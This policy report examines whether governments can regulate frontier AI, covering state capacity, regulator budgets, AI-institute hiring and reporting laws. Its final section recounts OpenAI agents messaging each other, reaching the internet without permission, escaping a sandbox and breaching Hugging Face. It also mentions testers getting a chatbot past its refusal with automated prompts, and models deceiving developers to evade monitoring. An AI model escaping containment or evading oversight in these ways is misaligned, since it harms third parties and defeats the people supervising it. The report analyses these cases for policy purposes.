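# Whether governments are equipped to regulate frontier AI

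## What regulating frontier AI asks of a government

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that companies build on them. A model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images to answer questions, write software and work through problems. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, send messages or change files by itself. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that only a small group of companies can do it. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. By mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar,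 R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares policy in seven countries and the EU.

The case for regulating frontier AI companies rests on what their models can do when misused or unsupervised. A model that finds software flaws for the software's owner can also find them for an attacker. Agents are harder to oversee because they can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews their work, and Prabhakar and colleagues observe that existing policy often does not directly address who should monitor them or intervene. Governments first addressed frontier risk together in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and companies added voluntary commitments at Seoul the next year. Whether to go further is a political choice, separate from a government's ability to do so, which political scientists study as state capacity.

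### What state capacity means

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without first bargaining with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A Roman emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but no means of taxing a distant subject's income at source. A modern democracy can collect such a tax, but its government must first win support for it.

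Regulation draws on infrastructural power, but Mann thought democracies were strong only against individuals and weak groups and "feeble in relation to dominant groups". The largest AI developers are about as dominant as companies get. China's state has more despotic power, but that does not necessarily make regulation easy, because despotic and infrastructural power vary independently in Mann's account. He suspected that despotic power had cost Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union some infrastructural power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

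Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) borrows the idea of infrastructural power and tries to make it measurable. It defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", leaving aside whether the rules are good or the government is democratic. An agency's performance then depends on its capacity and its autonomy. Capacity is its resources and the professional level of its staff. Autonomy is the discretion its political masters leave it, which shrinks as their instructions become more numerous and detailed. Performance plotted against autonomy forms an inverted U, because officials with no discretion can only follow the rulebook, while officials with too much start choosing their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did before the world wars. The best level of autonomy rises with capacity, because skilled staff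 make better use of discretion. On this view, a government goes wrong if it gives an office without specialists wide discretion over frontier models, or if it hires specialists and then dictates everything they do.

Scholars disagree about how to measure state capacity. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes two camps. One would judge a state by what it produces, such as health and schooling, and the other, Fukuyama's, by how its agencies function. The second camp has the better case for frontier AI, mainly because the harms people most fear are rare, so a year without one could reflect either a capable regulator or luck. Washington Monthly's *fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) identified another objection as a common theme among Fukuyama's critics, that he looks too much at governments and too little at governing by private bodies. For frontier AI, this objection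 is stronger than the first camp's, since developers do much of the safety testing of their own models.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, and it depends on staff, money, information, legal power and independence. Fukuyama stressed that capacity varies between agencies within a state, so a government with an excellent tax office may still have nobody who can judge a safety test of a frontier model.

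### Five tasks

Regulating frontier AI involves knowing what developers are building, testing it, deciding what to allow, enforcing the decision, and revising the rules as the technology changes. *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024), a paper on the gap between AI policy and the technical means of carrying it out, divides the work more coarsely into informing policy, turning it into requirements, and enforcing it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon et al., 2026) is closer to the list here, as it counts the practical power to understand, inspect, enforce and adapt as part of a state's ability to govern digital systems.

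**Knowing** what developers are doing requires a legal duty on them to report, and staff who can tell a complete report from an incomplete one. EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. But this duty doesn't reveal developers who fail to report, and in 2024 Reuel and colleagues found that no method existed for verifying that someone was training a large model. Chips that would count or limit their own computations were still only a proposal.

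**Testing** requires access to the model, preferably before release, along with computing power and people skilled at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a low score does not mislead. An evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do) can fail without anyone noticing. For example, testers might get poor results from a model after a week of trying, and someone more patient might later draw out the ability they missed. For some dangers there may be no test to run. Reuel and colleagues, citing a 2023 review, reported that evaluations did not yet exist for a wide range of risk scenarios, and that it was unclear whether existing ones measured what they were meant to measure.

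**Deciding** requires the legal power to refuse a release or attach conditions to it, and officials who understand what they are reviewing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority to refuse approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did not adequately understand the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software, which later played a part in two fatal crashes. Reuel and colleagues recount that FAA engineers did not fully grasp the software's risks, so it went through as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed.

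**Enforcing** rules takes investigators, penalties large enough to matter to very rich companies, and a fair chance of catching a breach. The chance of detection supports the other two, since firms comply more when they think they are likely to be caught. Engin and colleagues describe a failure in which a regulator orders a company to be transparent and then cannot tell whether it has complied.

**Revising** rules requires people who follow the technology and a legal way to change a rule without passing a new statute each time. Rules tied to one measurement probably become outdated fastest. The EU's threshold is based on training computation, but in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model showed how much reasoning ability a developer could add in post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. A model can therefore become much more capable with little additional computation. The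 Commission can amend the threshold without a new statute, but someone still has to notice that it is out of date.

### Who does this work now

Four public bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 to build evidence on the risks of advanced AI, tests frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the US Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests models by agreement with their developers. Both can only advise. The EU AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China can compel companies. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Cyberspace Administration is China's internet regulator, and companies must register many AI services with it before offering them to the Chinese public.

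In the country with the most advanced developers, the body that tests models cannot order developers to do anything. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, found no comprehensive federal AI statute there. Federal agencies rely on powers from older laws, and many of the binding rules come from the states. Britain similarly relies, at the national level, on each sector's existing regulator.

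### How large established regulators are

Drugs, nuclear power, aviation and banking give a rough idea of what technical regulation costs. The table below covers the US fiscal year 2026. The figures for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come from its budget request and its *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. Those for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) come from its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), and those for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, come from its budget summary. For aviation, the staff number comes from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) and the funding figure from OpenOMB, a site that publishes federal budget releases. The last column is simple division.

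| Regulator | Staff | Budget | Budget per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, all programmes | 18,057 | $7.00 billion | $387,000 |
| FDA, human drugs only | 6,929 | $2.50 billion | $361,000 |
| NRC | 2,802 | $0.97 billion | $347,000 |
| FAA, aviation safety office | 7,477 | $1.84 billion | $246,000 |
| OCC | 2,767 | $1.20 billion | $435,000 |

At these rates, an agency of 300 people would cost between $75 million and $130 million a year, excluding the computing power to test models. The British, American and European AI bodies are all far smaller than the smallest regulator in the table.

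The OCC budgets $1.07 billion for supervising banks, roughly nine times the figure of about $115 million for the activity it calls "regulate", which covers writing the rules. A debate about what an AI law should contain leaves out the cost of supervision.

These agencies are also shrinking, which shows that even a long-established regulator keeps its capacity only while the government funds it. The OCC's staff fell by a fifth in one year, from 3,482, and the FDA's fell by 11 percent. The NRC has asked for 7 percent fewer staff in fiscal 2027. *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that some senators at a May 2026 hearing wondered whether a smaller commission could keep up its standards.

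### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is the number of companies. The OCC supervises hundreds of banks and the FDA inspects factories around the world, while perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models. This is a reason to think a frontier AI regulator would need a much smaller staff. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs in an industry dominated by a few large manufacturers, is a closer match than any agency in the table. It received $379.2 million for 2026, according to AIA, the aerospace manufacturers' trade association, which was asking Congress for at least the same amount for 2027.

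The aircraft industry lobbies for its own examiners, probably because a manufacturer cannot bring a new aircraft to market until the FAA has certified it, so an understaffed certification office costs the manufacturer money. Drug companies are in the same position, and their user fees cover $1.8 billion of the FDA's $2.5 billion for human drugs. An AI developer in the United States needs no federal certificate to release a model, so it has little commercial reason to want the examiners well funded.

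The speed at which AI changes raises the estimate again. An approved drug stays the same molecule, but a developer can alter a model after release or connect it to new tools, so an examination of the model starts to go out of date at once. The price of querying a model at a fixed level of performance also fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, according to a figure cited by Prabhakar and colleagues. An ability that only a few well-funded users could afford when officials wrote a rule may be cheap by the time the rule applies.

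A frontier model has no stated use, unlike a drug, which the FDA examines for a stated illness at a stated dose. People can use the same model to draft contracts, get advice on chemistry and look for flaws in software. Its examiners therefore have to choose which dangers to look for, and for each one they need somebody who knows that field as well as somebody who knows AI. A regulator that based its staff size on the number of companies would have too few people to cover all the subjects.

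The hardest difference to make up for is that much of the knowledge about frontier models is held inside the companies that train them. Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX better than the FAA's did, but airlines, universities and rival manufacturers also know a great deal about aircraft. According to 2017 survey figures cited by Reuel and colleagues, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65 percent went into the private sector. Even John Nay and Troy Paredes of the company Norm Ai, who mainly want regulators to make room for AI, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* that agencies should hire more computer scientists and AI researchers, so that they can update rules that no longer fit the technology. A government that relies on developers for expertise instead risks regulatory capture, in which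 a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public.

### Ability and willingness

A government with a small budget and weak powers for regulating frontier AI may be unable to do more, or it may not want to. Fukuyama uses taxes to illustrate the difference. The United States collected far more in the two world wars than it does in peacetime, so its ordinary tax rates reflect a preference about the size of government.

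That leaves two questions. The first is whether governments have the people, money, information and legal power to be able to carry out the five tasks, given what developers have. The second is whether a government that had all of these would be willing to use them to slow its own developers while a rival country's developers carried on. This includes whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance if they agreed to slow down together.

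## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Each of the five tasks needs people who understand how frontier models work, and developers employ most of them. UK AISI and CAISI are the best examples of how governments compete for these people, because the two bodies do nearly the same work, recruit from the same companies and advertise their salaries.

### Which skills are scarce

Testing a frontier model requires a combination of expertise that one person seldom has. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four UK AISI staff trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused until they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. A machine-learning engineer can write that algorithm but needs a biologist to judge whether the instructions would work.

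CAISI has to cover a similar range. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams of software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, and measurement scientists. Staff also brief officials, so even gifted researchers are of limited use if they cannot explain their results to non-specialists. NIST has recruited for these jobs under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". It lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans.

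### What governments can pay

Most technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) earn between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an open call to researchers with ideas for controlling future AI agents. These jobs are exempt from the civil service's standard pay framework for digital specialists, and UK AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top grade, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles what a senior researcher can earn. The government's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary only, so at the top grade it comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if it covered the whole salary.

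The top rate hasn't changed recently. A 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, has the same £145,000 ceiling. The base salary has since risen by almost £6,000, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

Outside the senior leadership, the best-paid testers at CAISI and UK AISI earn almost the same salary. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists a range of $121,785 to $197,200, and the Indian Express report converts UK AISI's £145,000 to about $195,000.

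Developers pay far more, though nobody publishes a pay scale. According to the Indian Express report, many UK AISI staff gave up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. Such packages often consist largely of shares and may cover several years, so the table below uses two illustrative rates, $2 million a year (the smallest sum that "multimillion" can mean) and $500,000 a year (the same sum spread over four years). It compares them with CAISI's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026, reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

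| Yearly pay per researcher | Cost of 100 researchers | Multiple of CAISI's appropriation | Researchers that $10 million would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (CAISI's top rate) | $19.7 million | 2 | 50 |
| $500,000 | $50 million | 5 | 20 |
| $2 million | $200 million | 20 | 5 |

Even at government pay rates, 100 senior researchers would cost twice what Congress gives CAISI, not counting pensions, offices and computing power. If CAISI spent as much per employee as established US regulators do, 100 people would cost $25 million to $44 million a year. A House bill to write CAISI into law would raise its funding to $20 million, which is still below that range.

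Governments have some room to pay more. In March 2026 Britain's defence ministry advertised for a chief AI officer at up to £185,000, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. That is £40,000 more than UK AISI's best-paid researchers earn, though the job is a management post.

### From application to first day

NIST's application rules suit office computing better than AI research. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the formal title of a CAISI research scientist post as "IT Specialist". For a similar CAISI post, NIST required IT-related experience that demonstrated four competencies, including customer service. A doctorate did not count towards the minimum qualifications. Staff read only the first two pages of a résumé, and an established researcher's list of publications can run longer than that. The research scientist post was open for only 25 days over December 2025,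 and the frontier assessment post for only 20 days in February 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's hiring process is closer to a technology company's. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

The two bodies differ most over nationality. CAISI employs only US citizens, so it could not hire a Canadian or Indian researcher from OpenAI. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor their visas, although its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Xander Davies, who leads its team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

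Security clearance further reduces the pool of candidates. Everyone at UK AISI needs a criminal record check and a basic security check before starting. The next levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from California can therefore start work on some projects but may have to wait two years to apply for the clearance needed to join others. For at least one cyber job at CAISI, NIST instead asked for candidates who already held a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. This avoids the wait for a background investigation but rules out nearly everyone who has spent their career at an AI company.

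For people who hold shares in a developer, conflict-of-interest rules can matter more than salary. CAISI recruits file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and another each year. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading towards $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice to sell "expensive". Few researchers own as much as an early investor, but anyone with a developer's shares faces the same problem. Having worked for a developer can also be a political obstacle. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

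### How many there are, and who has left

UK AISI had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, according to the Indian Express report, and more than 100 technical staff alone by September, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Either the institute grew over the summer or the two writers counted differently, so the exact share of technical staff is uncertain, but they are clearly central to the institute. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI would have had around 30 people if UK AISI had about 100 at the time.

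Transformer reports that CAISI's 30 or so staff are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend.

Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute has been hiring much in late 2026. When NIST updated CAISI's careers page on 30 September, none of the six teams was recruiting. The AI Security Institute had eight listings in mid-October, but four of them only invited expressions of interest. By 23 November its careers page had no technical vacancies. The British government had promised it another £120 million a month earlier, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. It may take time to turn that promise into jobs.

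Staff have also been leaving CAISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its previous director, Chris Fall, took over in April and resigned in July. Individual reasons for leaving are mostly private, but researchers build their reputations largely by publishing, so a centre that cannot publish has less to offer them.

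UK AISI has lost senior people too. Its careers page carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving, now described as its former chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, described as its former research director. In October the institute was looking for a new research director. It has kept Jade Leung, until recently its chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion in September, and a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

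UK AISI is designed to have some turnover. In the Tech Nation job listing *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asked applicants to be able to stay for at least 24 months, and some staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Two years is long enough to test several generations of models, but short for learning how a government department works. People who leave also take with them unwritten knowledge of which attacks worked on which models.

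### What Washington has tried

The Biden administration ran a "talent surge" in 2023 and 2024 to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). All its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and Axios expected the cuts to gut the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and US law makes them easier to dismiss, so an agency that has just recruited scarce specialists stands to lose them first when it cuts staff.

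The institute survived under its new name, but cuts at NIST affected other technical work. CyberScoop reported that they affected a programme NIST runs with Canada to check the encryption in products the two governments buy. A NIST official said that critical and emerging technologies would get top priority for resources.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists into federal agencies for two-year terms. Such a scheme can fill posts quickly, but the February cuts had given applicants reason to doubt that a federal job would last even two years. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI was also seeking guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits in December, as well as new federal staff, because it had seventeen assignments under the White House's AI Action Plan.

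Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, defended the short-term approach at a House hearing in July 2026. He said that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needed to be able to recruit them "for tours of duty", which would take resources. A researcher on a tour of duty gives up one or two years' extra income instead of a career's worth. Short tours also keep a government's knowledge current, since people who left a developer five years ago would know little about how it trains models today. But the agency has to recruit continually, and its staff know that they may soon be asking the companies they test for a job.

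CAISI's posts already resemble tours of duty. Recruits may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless they receive written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". Their appointments can then run for up to four years without a new hiring competition.

The BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill, would extend the idea to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend federal networks and infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA would pilot a programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, research centres, universities and private companies. National laboratories are probably the most promising source, as many of their scientists already hold clearances and have no shares in a developer to sell. A company that lends an engineer to CISA might reasonably hope that the engineer will return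 with an understanding of how the agency works.

### How far pay explains the shortage

Specialists can earn more elsewhere, as Kratsios said, but this doesn't explain why Britain has done better than the United States. UK AISI and CAISI offer almost the same top salary. But UK AISI has more than three times the staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to the Bloomberg column in Mint. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector's.

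Much of the difference between UK AISI and CAISI is the number of posts each can afford. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, and an agency with no vacancies cannot hire people who would accept its salary. This suggests that CAISI should use any new money to create more jobs at existing salaries before trying to compete with developers on pay. Another $10 million would cover the salaries of 50 people at its top rate, or of five at $2 million each.

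Apart from pay, UK AISI promises recruits access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power, freedom from product deadlines and a chance to publish. It also has direct lines to the prime minister's office. Few employers outside the developers can match this for someone who wants to study whether a new model can help an attacker. But the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their top models, and a safety researcher inside a developer probably sees more. The institute also shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies.

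UK AISI's recruiting therefore depends on the developers' goodwill. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to models before release has been under threat. If a large developer stopped sharing its models, the institute would lose the chance to test them and part of what attracts researchers.

Job security used to be the standard compensation for lower government pay. UK AISI's direct employees still get a generous pension contribution and at least 25 days' annual leave. CAISI's recruits face the one-year trial and join a centre that lost two directors within three months. Writing CAISI into law may be the cheapest change under discussion, and Transformer suggests it might help the centre attract people by making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

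Pay probably still matters, especially for a larger agency. UK AISI has succeeded in hiring about a hundred people, and those who accept a large pay cut to test AI models are likely to be the ones most worried about AI. The Bloomberg column reports that many of its staff are concerned about new systems and want more government intervention. There may be another hundred people like them, but an agency of 300, the example in the previous section, would also have to hire people who simply want a good job. Pay probably matters more to people with families, mortgages and unvested shares, who tend to be the most experienced. A government that relied on conviction alone might therefore find it harder to hire senior staff than talented 25-year-olds.

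### Congress's knowledge gap

Legislators also need technical advice, especially in the United States. In parliamentary systems, civil servants develop much of the policy, but Congress has to write its own laws. In June 2026 two representatives released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models, and few congressional offices have anyone who could check the technical parts. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". He sees a shortage of technical talent throughout politics, and a worse one on the right. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, which collects these accounts, warns that companies are supplying the missing expertise through briefings.

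Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice on technology. Over 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Germany kept its equivalent, so its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

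The nearest American replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment is a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up in 2019. The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full substitute.

Fellowships supply some technical staff. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career conservative staff. Critics object that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they are broadly good, especially when they persuade a technical person to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

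The critics have a point, but without the fellows, many offices would have nobody to question what a company tells them, and a fellow at least works for the legislator. Permanent committee staff would be better because they would still be there when a law needed amending and would not owe their jobs to an outside funder.

Congress could easily afford technical staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. Unlike CAISI, Congress doesn't need anyone else to approve the money, because it sets the size and budgets of its own support agencies. According to Transformer, Congress hasn't acted because voters often assume it is already overstaffed, so few politicians are willing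 to argue for hiring more people.

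## What governments are told and what they can inspect

Even governments that hire good technical staff depend on developers for most of the facts those staff need. A developer knows which models it is training, which ones its employees already use, and what went wrong in recent tests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe "a major knowledge gap" between companies and governments. They expect the gap to widen because developers will probably use their own models first and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

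### How the information gets out

A government usually learns about a training run only if the developer reports it. In the EU, developers must report a run within two weeks of it passing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. US federal law has no equivalent requirement.

Governments have a harder time learning about models that a company uses only internally, because most disclosure rules take effect at release. California is a partial exception. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the governor's emergency office, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement is weak in that it covers only the assessments developers make. Arnold and Llerena say that rules of this kind give companies a reason to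 make fewer assessments, or to look less hard.

Failed safety tests become public more often, since developers usually publish some results alongside a new model, but they choose which results to include. A government can run its own tests, demand the developer's records where the law allows, or hear from an employee. An employee can raise something that no official knew to ask about, but may be risking a very well-paid career. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, protects employees who report certain risks or breaches. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to also set up secure channels to the offices that could act on such reports.

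Victims and journalists can also bring incidents to light. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September 2026 to an undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. A company's silence is poor evidence that nothing has happened. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Meta disclosed such a failure soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

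### Voluntary access in the United States

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, which make it easier to elicit the models' capabilities.

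Outsiders can't easily check what the companies promised. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The public therefore can't easily tell whether the agreements cover models that a company never means to release, or whether companies have to report incidents.

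President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second voluntary route. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order sets no minimum period of access. It also rules out using these provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

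The order defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Outsiders also can't see the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that classified thresholds could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone, and asks whether officials might use the reviews to extract concessions from developers. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

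The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House on 10 November, would make access compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, which could be extended by another 30. The government would learn far more than it does under the June order, but the duty would arise only before release or deployment, so it might not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

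### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words.

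The definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

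The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test them and to give those records to the EU AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information late that month. Before then it had to negotiate. According to PPC Land (2026), it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June for access to a model, and that access also needed American permission. Binding requests let the Commission obtain records that a company would rather not share, but officials have to know what to ask for. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market.

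| Channel | What the developer provides | How fast | Legal cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to unreleased models | As agreed | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
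| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |
| EU AI Act | Notice of very large training runs | Two weeks | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Documentation | By the date in the request | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Fines |

The state fines are unlikely to deter developers by themselves, because a million dollars is less than some developers pay a single researcher. An investigation would probably worry a company more if it were public, but outsiders may not know that one exists. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the allegation, and the office of California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs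 the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents built on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

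| Date | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal service; staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of that service; OpenAI took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July |
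| 16 July | Hugging Face and the public | An autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, which did not know whose it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It had read about the breach and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI disclosed its part |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports |

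Eight weeks passed between the first sightings and OpenAI's disclosure, and for most of that time the information stayed inside the company. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered, although another team had seen them do it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. If a law requires a report within 15 days of discovery, the deadline therefore depends on what counts as discovery. If California had required a report on the May activity, it would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had gone public.

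Law enforcement heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had already reported it when it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later said it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

A deputy director at California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to KQED, this is because the law excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain that this exclusion applies, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. They think the requirement of greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and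 did limited financial damage. They also point out that a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law covers it, even though a report is meant to start the investigation.

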